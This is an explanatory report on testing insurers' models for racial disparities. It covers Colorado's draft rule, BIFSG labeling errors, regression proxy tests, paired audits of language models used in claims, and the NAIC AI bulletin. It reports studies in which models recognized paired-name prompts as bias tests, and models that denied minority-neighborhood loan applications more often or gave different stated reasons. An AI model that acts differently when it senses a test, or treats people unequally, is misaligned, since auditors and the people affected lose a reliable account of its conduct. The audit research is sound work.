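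Xin and colleagues compared BIFSG's labels for 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the race the voters had reported. About 81% of the labels were right. Of the voters whom BIFSG labeled Black, 74% were Black. Xin and colleagues call the 74% the accuracy for Black voters, but the figure does not count Black voters whom BIFSG labeled as another race. Their table shows that BIFSG labeled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White.

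### How wrong labels change the gap

Mislabeling puts some applicants in the wrong group, which usually makes the groups look more alike. Suppose the life insurer's applicants are mislabeled at the North Carolina rates for Black and White voters, and that the errors are unrelated to who gets approved.

| BIFSG label | Black applicants | White applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 667 | 68 | 82.7% |
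| White | 333 | 932 | 87.9% |

The measured gap is 5.2 points, but the real gap is 8. At these error rates, a real gap of 7.7 points would be measured at just under five, so a five-point threshold would miss some real gaps well above that size.

In practice, errors in inferred race are not random, and they can also make a gap look larger. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average auto insurance quote for their ZIP code, age and sex. The quotes came from up to six insurers and were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Random labeling errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with BIFSG labels it was $3.42.

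This is probably because BIFSG's labels and auto premiums both depend on where people live. A White driver in a mostly Black neighborhood is more likely to be labeled Black and also pays the neighborhood's higher premium. A life insurer that ignores addresses is probably closer to the first case, in which labeling errors hide part of the gap.

Research on other subjects has found errors in both directions. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased measured gaps in approval by up to 43%. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found that BISG generally understates gaps, and proposed a correction that uses surnames differently. The correction reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters. It assumes that, among people of the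 same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Insurers would have to check that assumption for their own decisions.

Xin and colleagues conclude that analysts should treat tests that use estimated race as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. As an alternative, they suggest that a trusted third party hold customers' race data and run the tests without showing the data to the insurer.

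### Five ways to measure the same gap

New York's circular letter on AI in underwriting and pricing names several measures that insurers might use, including the adverse impact ratio, the denials odds ratio and standardized mean differences, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). Colorado's draft relies on the marginal effect. The measures for the life insurer, calculated with applicants' true race, are as follows.

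| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 90% − 82% | 8 points |
| Adverse impact ratio: one group's approval rate divided by the other's | 82 ÷ 90 | 0.91 |
| Odds ratio for denial: the odds of denial in one group divided by those in the other | (18 ÷ 82) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 1.98 |
| Standardized mean difference: the gap divided by the typical spread of outcomes within a group | 0.08 ÷ 0.345 | 0.23 |
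| Marginal effect: the change in the chance of approval that a statistical model associates with group membership, with other listed factors held constant | Depends on those factors | 8 points if there are none |

How serious the disparity looks depends on the measure. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat an adverse impact ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as a warning sign, and the life insurer's 0.91 is comfortably above that. But the 8-point gap exceeds a five-point threshold, and the odds of denial for Black applicants are almost double those for White applicants.

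The adverse impact ratio stays close to 1 when an insurer approves nearly everyone, even if denial rates differ greatly between groups. If an insurer approved 99% of White applicants and 91% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.92, but Black applicants would be denied nine times as often and the odds ratio for denial would be 9.8. An insurer that approved 90% of White applicants would fail the four-fifths test only if it approved fewer than 72% of Black applicants. The odds ratio is therefore more useful to a regulator who wants to protect people from wrongful denials.

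The standardized mean difference is more useful for amounts, such as premiums or risk scores, because it puts results measured in different units on one scale.

### Colorado's draft test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* covers life insurers that use external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), or models that draw on them, in underwriting. The Division released it for informal comment on September 28, 2023. It would have worked as follows:

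1. **Estimate race.** The insurer applies BIFSG to everyone who has applied since it began using ECDIS in underwriting. The categories are Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White.
2. **Test approvals.** The insurer fits a logistic regression, a formula that estimates how each factor relates to a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. It includes estimated race, and may also include policy type, the amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. These permitted factors are the controls.
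3. **Apply two thresholds.** If a group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants with a p-value below 0.05, the insurer looks at the marginal effect. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) A gap of five percentage points or more leads to step 5.
4. **Test premiums.** The insurer fits a linear regression, the equivalent for amounts, to the premium per $1,000 of coverage, with the same controls. If the difference is statistically significant and a group's rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies, the insurer also goes to step 5.
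5. **Test individual variables.** The insurer fits two more regressions with all of its underwriting variables, one without race and one with it. If the coefficient (the estimated effect) of any ECDIS variable differs between the two, the draft deems that variable, and the model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then fix the problem.

The insurer would have filed its results every year, starting on April 1, 2024.

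With true race and no controls, the life insurer's 8-point gap has a p-value far below 0.05 and leads to step 5. The North Carolina labeling errors reduce the measured gap to 5.2 points, which still leads to step 5, but with a p-value only just below 0.05.

The premium threshold is harder to exceed for a large group, because the average for all policies includes the group itself. If half the customers were Black and half were White, the Black customers' rate would have to be about 10.5% above the White rate to be 5% above the average. In September 2024, the American Academy of Actuaries agreed with other participants that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because they depend on many factors outside the models.

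The draft covered only race and ethnicity, although the statute also protects other traits. Milliman explains that race and ethnicity can be inferred from commonly available data, and that the Division had set no timeline for the other traits.

*Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented its own version on June 17, 2024. The Division held a meeting on it that September but was still considering what the testing standards should be a year later.

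Discussions about auto insurance began in April 2023, and discussions about health insurance began in February 2024. Auto insurers' trade groups argued that rules written for life insurance fit their business badly. Traffic violations and where a customer keeps the car are long-established factors in auto insurance, but they might count as outside data in other lines.

Connecticut may require its own testing. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Insurance Business, December 4, 2026) reported a proposal that would cover claims, which Colorado's draft leaves out.

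### Which factors may explain a gap?

The life insurer might attribute its 8-point gap to applicants' health. Suppose 20% of its White applicants and 40% of its Black applicants have a serious condition on record.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious condition | 752 of 800 (94%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 4 points |
| Serious condition | 148 of 200 (74%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 4 points |
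| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 8 points |

Among applicants with similar health, the gap is 4 points, so a regression that controls for health history gives a marginal effect of about 4 points and the insurer passes. Without that control, the insurer fails on the same decisions.

The draft's permitted controls do not include health history. The American Academy of Actuaries said it appeared to belong on the list and asked the Division to explain how it had chosen the controls. The statute allows the use of medical information in life insurance, which gives this argument some support. Controlling for health history would also make the test more precise in measuring the effect of outside data, which are the law's main concern.

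But insurers could abuse the test if they can choose any controls. If the life insurer's credit data caused the remaining 4-point gap, adding the credit score as a control would reduce the gap to zero, and the insurer would pass by controlling for the variable under suspicion. A defensible list of controls would include accepted risk factors and exclude the outside data being tested. Some accepted factors are harder to classify because, for example, a medical record can reflect unequal access to care.

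The definition of a control also matters. The Academy pointed out that the draft's "policy type" puts all permanent life insurance in one category. That would combine fully underwritten policies with simplified and final-expense policies, which have different expected mortality. If Black customers bought more final-expense policies, the regression could attribute a price difference between products to race. The Academy also said in July 2024 that, in the trade group's version, the model's output might already reflect the controls, in which case the test would count them twice.

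The North Carolina data, which use real prices, show how much controls can matter. The table gives differences from White voters' average premium in dollars a month.

| Group and source of race | No controls | Age and gender | Age, gender and neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, self-reported | 2.66 | 2.55 | 1.74 |
| Black, BIFSG | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic, self-reported | 3.55 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
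| Hispanic, BIFSG | 3.32 | 1.51 | 1.14 |

Age and gender account for more than half of the Hispanic gap but almost none of the Black gap. Many states let insurers price by both, so the reduction in the Hispanic gap is fairly easy to defend.

The neighborhood controls are more doubtful. They reduce the gap for people who report being Black by about another third, but income, poverty and unemployment were not pricing factors in these data. Every quote was for the same car and driving record, so race could be related to price only through age, gender and ZIP code. Controlling for a ZIP code's poverty therefore removes part of the difference that a regulator might want to find. It helps describe where the gap comes from, but does not show that expected losses justify it.

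### Does the variable test find proxies?

Step 5 of the draft is meant to find variables that stand in for race, using an idea similar to comparing drivers' credit scores within each group. If adding race to the regression shrinks a variable's effect, some of that variable's predictive power came from its correlation with race.

The Academy objected that coefficients often change when an analyst adds any variable, because a regression estimates them jointly. This is a strong criticism because the draft sets no minimum change, so even a shift in the fourth decimal place would make a variable unfairly discriminatory. The Academy did not recommend a threshold but offered to help the Division set one.

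A less obvious weakness is that the draft applies the comparison to the insurer's own decisions, while the credit score comparison uses the cost of claims. Suppose an insurer charges $2.00 per $1,000 of coverage, plus 50 cents for a low credit score. A regression of its premiums on credit scores finds an effect of 50 cents. Adding race to the regression doesn't change that effect, because the score already explains every difference in price. The score would therefore pass the test even if it predicted deaths only because it stood in for race.

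The coefficients change only if the regression doesn't exactly reproduce the insurer's formula, or if something else, such as an underwriter's judgment, also affects the price. To find a pure proxy for race, the analyst would have to test whether the score still predicts deaths after controlling for race. That is harder for life insurers than for auto insurers because it takes years to record enough deaths.

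*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a statistical problem with using regression to compare prices. The usual formulas for statistical significance assume that outcomes contain random variation, but a pricing formula gives the same customer the same price every time. The regression's errors therefore come from its failure to match the pricing formula. In the paper's data, correcting for this changed the estimated uncertainty by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction.

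The error is worse for the proxy comparison. Analysts normally treat the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. This overstates the uncertainty, so real changes look like chance.

Huang and Hooker applied their methods to publicly available quotes from 34 Illinois auto insurers. After controls for risk and geography, all 34 charged more in minority ZIP codes than in White ones, by $34 to $158 a year. The standard proxy test flagged none of the insurers. The corrected test found a statistically significant change for all 34, and for 16 the change also exceeded the researchers' size threshold.

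These results show that an insurer could pass or fail a proxy test depending on the formula used to calculate the test's uncertainty. They do not establish that any of the insurers broke the law. The researchers compared ZIP codes, not individual customers, used estimated race, and describe the exercise as an illustration of the method.

### Small samples and the choice of method

An insurer can also pass because it has few customers. If the life insurer had only 100 applicants in each group, approval rates of 90% and 82% would give a p-value of about 0.10, so the draft would require no further testing of approvals even though the gap is the same 8 points. The Academy raised this concern on behalf of small insurers and fraternal societies, and in 2024 it questioned whether Colorado generates enough life insurance applications for reliable results.

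Large samples cause the opposite problem, since even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 90% and 89% would give a p-value of about 0.02. The draft handles this case well because the test ends when the gap is below five percentage points.

For small samples, Huang and Hooker propose equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines have the same effect. The insurer has to show that any gap lies within a tolerance, such as five points, and does not pass just because the analyst fails to find a gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.5 points at 90% confidence, so it clearly exceeds the tolerance. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 8 points, so the real gap could be anywhere from zero to 16. Huang and Hooker would record that result as "Insufficient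 Information" rather than a pass. A regulator would still have to decide what to do about a small insurer that never has enough data, and might pool several years of applications or several companies' results.

The American Academy of Actuaries' broadest request was that insurers be allowed to adopt better methods of inferring race as they appear, perhaps with the commissioner's approval. In 2024 it supported letting them use several methods and consider a reasonable range of results. BIFSG makes so many errors that a rule requiring one version of it indefinitely would be hard to justify.

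An insurer that can choose the census year, the labeling rule and the controls after seeing the results can look for a combination that passes. Huang and Hooker would require insurers to specify all such choices in advance. The commissioner could also allow new methods, as long as the commissioner approves each insurer's plan before it runs the test.

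## Can the same tests be run on a language model?

Only some of the tests can be run on a language model. An insurer can compare approval rates and payments between groups of customers, because that comparison uses only the results. It cannot run the part of Colorado's draft test that examines input variables one at a time, because a claim file is not a list of variables. The usual substitute is a paired audit, in which an auditor gives the model the same file twice, changing only a signal of a protected trait, such as the claimant's name.

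Nobody appears to have published a paired audit of a language model that decides insurance claims or applications. Audits in mortgage lending, health care and police dispatch have found anything from no detectable bias to gaps of 20 percentage points, and some of that spread probably comes from how researchers designed the audits.

### What changes when the input is text

A pricing model has a fixed set of inputs, so if its credit score turns out to stand in for race, the insurer can delete that column and refit the model. The Connecticut driver's claim file has no such columns to delete. Her name is on every page, her address shows her neighborhood, and her letters show how she writes. The medical notes may mention a pregnancy, or an illness such as sickle cell disease that is more common among Black Americans. The police report may record that the officer called an interpreter.

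Deleting these signals works poorly. Software can remove names and addresses, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of nine language models in which résumés stripped of identifying details still revealed demographic identity through their prose. The insurer also can't delete the medical history from an injury claim, because the claim depends on it.

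A language model's output is also less stable. The model can give different answers about the same file on different runs, and the vendor can update it without notice, so an insurer could use a different version from the one it tested.

### A paired audit of 1,000 files

Suppose the driver's insurer uses a language model to recommend whether to pay. An auditor takes 1,000 past claim files and makes two copies of each. One copy has a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Everything else is identical.

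| | White name: pay | White name: deny |
|---|---|---|
| **Black name: pay** | 700 | 20 |
| **Black name: deny** | 40 | 240 |

In 940 pairs the name made no difference to the recommendation. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 60. If names had no effect, we would expect about 30 of those pairs to go against each group. The test statistic is (40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20), or about 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in 100, so the auditor has good evidence that the name affects the recommendation. The effect is modest, with denial rates of 28% for Black names and 26% for White names.

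The auditor chooses the names, so nobody has to estimate a customer's race with BIFSG. An insurer with few Black customers can still run 1,000 pairs. But the audit detects only the effect of the signal the auditor changed, so swapping names would not show that a model penalizes second-language writing.

The auditor should also run identical files twice. Suppose that 58 of the 1,000 recommendations change between runs, 30 in one direction and 28 in the other. Names may still matter even if changing them alters only 60 recommendations, because those 60 changes could be mostly in one direction.

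*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows why that conclusion would be wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the expected share of pairs that change equals the rate at which identical files change (averaged over the two versions) plus the square of the signal's effect. If a Black name raised every claimant's chance of denial by two percentage points, it would add 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to that share, or less than one changed pair in 1,000. The evidence of bias is the direction of the changes, which split 40 to 20 instead of 30 to 28. Even the direction can mislead if a name hurts claimants in some kinds of claim and helps them in others, because the effects may cancel out.

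Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients to measure how much its decisions varied. Decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. An instruction to "flag anything suspicious" in a claim file also gives no criteria.

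Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Setting it to zero removed the variation in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they reached through a vendor's servers still changed its answer in about 2% of comparisons, so an insurer that rents a model should not assume that a temperature of zero makes it consistent.

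### What audits have found so far

The only test on insurance data concerns pricing and was not a fairness study. In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) tested their embedding-based pricing method by adding a line of text to each of 100,000 descriptions of French motor policyholders. "Race: Black" raised the average predicted claim frequency by 12.8%, and "Race: White" raised it by 14.6%. But "Favourite colour: blue" raised it by 16.1%, and a line giving the policyholder's height raised it by 20.9%. The system apparently reacted to any unfamiliar line. Without the irrelevant lines, the researchers could easily have mistaken these increases for an effect of race.

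Mortgage lending is the closest parallel to underwriting. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. The second version kept the applicant's finances the same but changed the neighborhood from one with many minority residents to a mostly White one with a similar income in the same metropolitan area.

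Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when the neighborhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was mostly White. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. Among the New York applications it denied in both versions, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighborhood ones. Another model cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods, although the applications contained no credit information.

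These gaps would probably not be the same size at insurers. The prompt stated the neighborhood's minority percentage, which an insurer has no reason to do. It also left out information that a human underwriter would have, such as the credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood. The models were also much smaller than leading commercial ones. The finding about reasons matters more for insurance, because an insurer has to explain a denial accurately. An audit that counted only denials would have found no problem with Mistral-7B.

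Young and Matthews found much less bias in pain treatment. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, on six short cases of their own and, for most configurations, 50 written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, either stated or signaled by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, ratings of pain severity differed by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and a few were compatible with a gap of more than ten percentage points. Within single models, the few differences that remained significant after correction all favored Black patients.

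This is good evidence that recent models can treat patients almost identically when the case is short and the answer takes a fixed form. A claim file is longer and messier and may leave more open to interpretation.

Demographic cues seem to affect models' answers much more when a case is ambiguous. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models assign one of five priority levels to invented emergency calls. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin, with the calls in each pair differing only in a cue to religion, sex or race, and collected 19,800 answers. For violence in progress, the cue moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. For ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, the average was 0.207.

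The direction of the effect also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the call's priority when he had left a bag in the subway but lowered it, on average, when he was loitering. An auditor who averaged the two would understate how much the cue mattered. Fifteen invented calls are a small basis for generalizing, but a similar pattern is plausible in insurance. A model is unlikely to treat two otherwise identical windshield claims differently because of a name, but is more likely to do so when the file leaves doubt about whether an injury predates the crash.

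Researchers inserted the cues in all of these audits. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead used people's own writing. They took about 8,000 real chatbot conversations from people who had reported their ethnicity, sex and age, and placed each conversation before the same set of questions on subjects such as medical symptoms, legal rights and eligibility for benefits. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking. In some subjects, the two models they tested answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and White users, or for women and men.

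Many of the differences were small. Recommended starting salaries, for instance, differed by at most a little over $400. The design also controls for less than a paired audit does, because the conversations differed in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may not describe Black Americans. Still, a claims model reads the claimant's own letters, and a name-swapping audit would miss any effect of her writing style on the model's output.

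### How far the audit determines the result

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) investigated why audits disagree. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending five recent models 40,726 requests, using files that differed only in the applicant's name. They didn't find it, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

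The order of the list had the largest effect they measured. When a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same scale. The difference between the two was within the margin of error, so the paper's title somewhat overstates this result. The order could still matter in claims triage, because if an insurer's software lists claims by ZIP code before a model ranks them for investigation, some neighborhoods would always be listed first.

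The researchers also found that models can recognize when they are being tested. When asked to rank four copies of a profile that differed only in name, the models always tied them. Asked afterward what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect the otherwise identical text. Either way, an insurer learns very little by showing a model both versions at once.

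Other choices can create a bias that isn't there or hide one that is:

- **The names.** One model in Young and Matthews's study seemed to rate everyone's pain higher than a White man's. Most of the difference came from a single White man's name, Greg Baker. With the other White man's name, Todd Walsh, it almost disappeared.
- **The kind of signal.** Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signaled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. Names and conversations showed little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often showed one, and its direction could depend on the signal.
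- **The mix of files.** Vohra and Ravikiran at first saw a reworded instruction lower the scores of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The Black and White names in that sample had been on different applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01.
- **The average.** In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Gemini 3 Flash gave women too low a priority 0.91 times as often as men among patients aged 18 to 44, but 2.13 times as often among those 65 and over.

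The last example is from *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which also broke its results down by race and found reversals that the overall average hid. An insurer that reports one figure for sex and another for race could miss a problem that affects only older women.

### Setting a pass mark

A regulator might want to set one simple limit, such as allowing no more than 5% of pairs to change. Suppose two insurers each run 1,000 pairs.

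| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes when identical files run twice | 87 | 0 |
| Pairs that change against Black names | 44 | 30 |
| Pairs that change against White names | 43 | 0 |
| Share of pairs that change | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Result under the 5% limit | Fails | Passes |
| McNemar's statistic | 0.01 | 30 |

Insurer A's model is erratic but treats the groups alike, while Insurer B's model denies 30 claims only because of a Black name. The limit wrongly fails Insurer A and passes Insurer B. Erratic decisions are also a problem, but a regulator should measure them separately.

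McNemar's test handles both correctly, but like the significance tests in Colorado's draft, it can miss a real gap in a small sample. If the auditor in the earlier example had run only 100 pairs and found four changes against Black names and two against White names, the statistic would be 0.67 and the insurer would pass despite the same two-point gap. Equivalence testing, which Huang and Hooker propose for pricing models, avoids this problem.

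The tolerance for a gap in a paired audit should be smaller than the five points in Colorado's draft. Colorado's threshold applies to real applicants, who differ in ways the controls may not capture. The files in a paired audit are identical, so differences in risk can't explain a gap. With 1,000 pairs, a two-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.3 points at 90% confidence, so the model would comfortably pass a five-point test. A two-point gap would mean 2,000 extra denials for every 100,000 claims from Black customers.

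An insurer could also pass by choosing easy files. If all 20 extra denials in the example came from 200 borderline claims, the gap among those claims would be ten percentage points, and a sample of routine claims would show no gap. A regulator would therefore need to specify the share of borderline files, the signals and the number of pairs, or approve each insurer's choices before the audit. Even then, a pass applies only to the configuration the insurer tested.

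### What a usable test plan would contain

The plan should start with outcome data from live use, because only live data reflect how customers write and what their files contain. The insurer would record denials, payments as a share of the amount claimed, days to a decision, referrals to investigators and successful appeals. It would then compare these outcomes across racial groups estimated with BIFSG, applying the regression tests already used for predictive models. BIFSG's errors, which Xin and colleagues measured, would affect the comparison, and it cannot show whether the model or an adjuster caused a gap.

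Paired audits can help with the question of cause. The insurer should use its own past claims and the same prompt, document retrieval and settings as in live use, and send the two copies in separate requests. It should use several names per group and at least one other signal, such as dialect. Two further checks would show whether the audit itself works:

- Pairs with two names from the same group should show no gap.
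- A gap that the auditor plants on purpose should show up at about the right size. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 places in their triage rankings and measured 0.48, but they could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

The auditor should also remove any earlier recommendation from the file. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of answers. An audit that left such a rating in the file would find no bias, because the model would be copying the rating instead of making its own judgment. An adjuster's note that reads "recommend denial" could have the same effect.

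If the model only summarizes files, the auditor has no decisions to compare, but can check whether both summaries mention the facts that matter, such as the doctor's note that supports the claim, and apply McNemar's test to the omissions. For denials, the auditor should also compare the stated reasons.

Repeat runs on the same case show how much of the variation in a model's answers is unrelated to the customer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their main model five times and took the majority answer, disagreement between identical cases fell by 39%. An insurer might reduce variation in the same way on borderline claims, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

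Finally, the insurer should repeat the audit after every change to the model, the prompt or the way it runs the model. Young and Matthews compared two copies of Google's Gemma 3, one compressed to run on their own computer and one running on a vendor's servers. The vendor's copy recommended the high opioid dose about 24 percentage points more often. The gaps between patient groups did not detectably change, so the study is evidence that a new setup can change decisions but not that it creates bias.

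The evidence on prompts is more direct. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood, its average gap in denial rates fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points. When they told it instead to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap rose to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair increased another model's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. An insurer that adds such an instruction to reduce a gap could widen it, and would not know without retesting.

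The insurer should also rerun a fixed set of pairs regularly, perhaps monthly, to catch unannounced updates to the model. The cost should be manageable. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 responses from hosted models, although a 200-page claim file would cost far more to process than their short cases. If a retest fails and the vendor has withdrawn the previous version, the insurer would need enough adjusters to decide those claims without the model until the problem is fixed.

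## What does the NAIC model bulletin require, and how is it examined?

The NAIC's model bulletin does not require insurers to audit a language model in this way. It encourages testing and says each insurer should keep a written set of controls over its AI systems, called an AIS Program. The NAIC adopted the bulletin on December 4, 2023, and by May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued their own versions. These bulletins explain how a department interprets existing law, so they mostly set out expectations rather than legal duties.

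Departments check on insurers through their ordinary examinations. The NAIC has drafted a common set of questions for this purpose, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which 12 states piloted from March to September 2026.

### Expectations and legal duties

The bulletin starts with existing law. It lists the NAIC's model laws on unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance disclosure, property and casualty rates, and market conduct surveillance, and each state substitutes its own statutes. Bulletins from the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation (2024) and the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance (2025), both titled *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*, open with almost identical reminders that these laws cover decisions made with AI.

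The longest part describes the AIS Program. It should cover every AI system that makes or supports decisions in regulated insurance work, including systems the insurer buys, and senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for it. Insurers should also have a process for telling affected customers that AI is in use. In practice, the program consists of

- written policies that set out who approves and monitors each system and how employees report problems;
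- an inventory of models, with documentation, checks on data quality and bias, and testing before and after launch;
- a way of vetting vendors before buying their data or models, and contract terms that let the insurer oversee them.

Each insurer decides how strict its controls should be by assessing the risk to its customers. It considers the kind of decision, the harm an error could cause, how much people are involved in the final decision, and how well it can explain the result.

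The last part of the bulletin lists what a department's examiners may request: the AIS Program and evidence that the insurer follows it, the documentation and test results of a particular model, and vendor contracts. Insurers can expect these requests whether or not they have a written program.

| Item | Status | Source of its force |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that comply with the trade practices, claims and rating laws | Legal duty | State statutes |
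| A written AIS Program | Expected | The bulletin |
| Tests for errors and unfair discrimination | Encouraged | The bulletin |
| Audit rights and cooperation clauses in vendor contracts | Expected where appropriate and available | The bulletin |
| Answers to an examiner's questions | Legal duty when the department uses its examination powers | State examination law |

An insurer does not break the law just by lacking an AIS Program, and the bulletin lets insurers show in other ways that they comply. But lacking a program could hurt the insurer later, because a commissioner can take away the license of an insurer that reasonably should have known it was breaking the law. If the Connecticut driver's insurer denied hundreds of claims because a language model misread an exclusion, it would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the risk, because the department had sent it a bulletin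 about that risk.

The expectations for vendor contracts are probably the hardest to meet. The insurer should try to get the right to audit the vendor or receive audit reports, and the vendor's promise to cooperate with regulators. A small insurer that rents a model from a large AI developer has little power to insist on either. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls an insurer runs itself.

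The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, argued during drafting that the bulletin concentrated on insurers' processes when it should have required them to test outcomes. The criticism is fair, because an insurer could have a complete AIS Program without ever comparing denial rates between groups of customers. The bulletin sets no method, threshold or schedule for that comparison. Colorado's governance rule is binding, but it has had the same gap while the state works on its testing rules.

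### Which states have adopted it

Of the 25 jurisdictions that NAIC (2026) counted as of May 1, 21 issued their versions of the bulletin in 2024 and four in 2025, most recently Hawaii in December. The documents have different names, such as "administrative letter" in Virginia and "technical assistance advisory" in Washington State. The NAIC does not guarantee that each version contains everything in the model.

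Another four states (California, Colorado, New York and Texas) have their own rules or guidance. That leaves 22 states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, with neither the bulletin nor their own rules or guidance. Insurers there must still comply with state laws on unfair practices, but the state insurance department has not told them through the bulletin what controls it expects.

Connecticut's version requires an annual certification, which the model does not, according to a summary by the law firm Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). The state already had a certification on insurers' use of big data under a 2022 notice. *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024) explains that the 2024 bulletin replaced that notice. Day Pitney asked whether the change meant a softer stance on data, since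 the department had previously concentrated on big data.

The NAIC model bulletin does not require insurers to certify their compliance each year. In a state that does, an examiner who finds no working controls at an insurer can ask why it signed the certification.

Wisconsin addresses its bulletin to all entities it regulates, which seems to include insurance agents as well as companies. Vermont addresses its bulletin only to insurers that hold a certificate of authority.

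California may be moving toward new rules. Its 2022 bulletin dealt with allegations of racial bias in marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims. In November 2026 the state's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Putting a claims-summary model through the Supplement

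The Supplement consists of four questionnaires, Exhibits A to D. Regulators choose whether to use them, and can cut them down for a narrow examination. The exhibits add to examiners' existing handbooks, and those handbooks still determine which companies they examine.

Suppose the Connecticut driver's insurer licenses a language model to summarize claim files for its adjusters, and an examiner sends the company version 5.0 of the Supplement, the NAIC's draft from the end of August 2026.

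In **Exhibit A**, the insurer reports its AI systems and models in 12 areas, such as marketing, underwriting and claims, plus a category for anything else. For each area, it enters the number of AI systems in use and the number added recently. It then enters the number of models with a direct consumer impact in three columns: generalized linear models (GLMs), the statistical formulas behind many insurance prices; generative and agentic models; and all other machine learning. It fills in three more columns, for the same model types, with the number of models that have a material financial impact.

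Only models that augment or automate decisions can have a direct consumer impact. An insurer with four claims tools, each with one model, would have the following counts.

| Claims tool | Level | AI systems in use | Direct impact: GLMs | Direct impact: generative or agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that condenses claim files | Support | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model that proposes settlements | Augmentation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
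| Agent that approves and pays windshield claims | Automation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM that suggests a value for an injury claim | Augmentation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **1** | **2** |

The summary tool is included in the first total but not in later ones. If the insurer changed the prompt so that each summary ended with a recommended payment, the tool would count as augmentation and the last total would rise to three.

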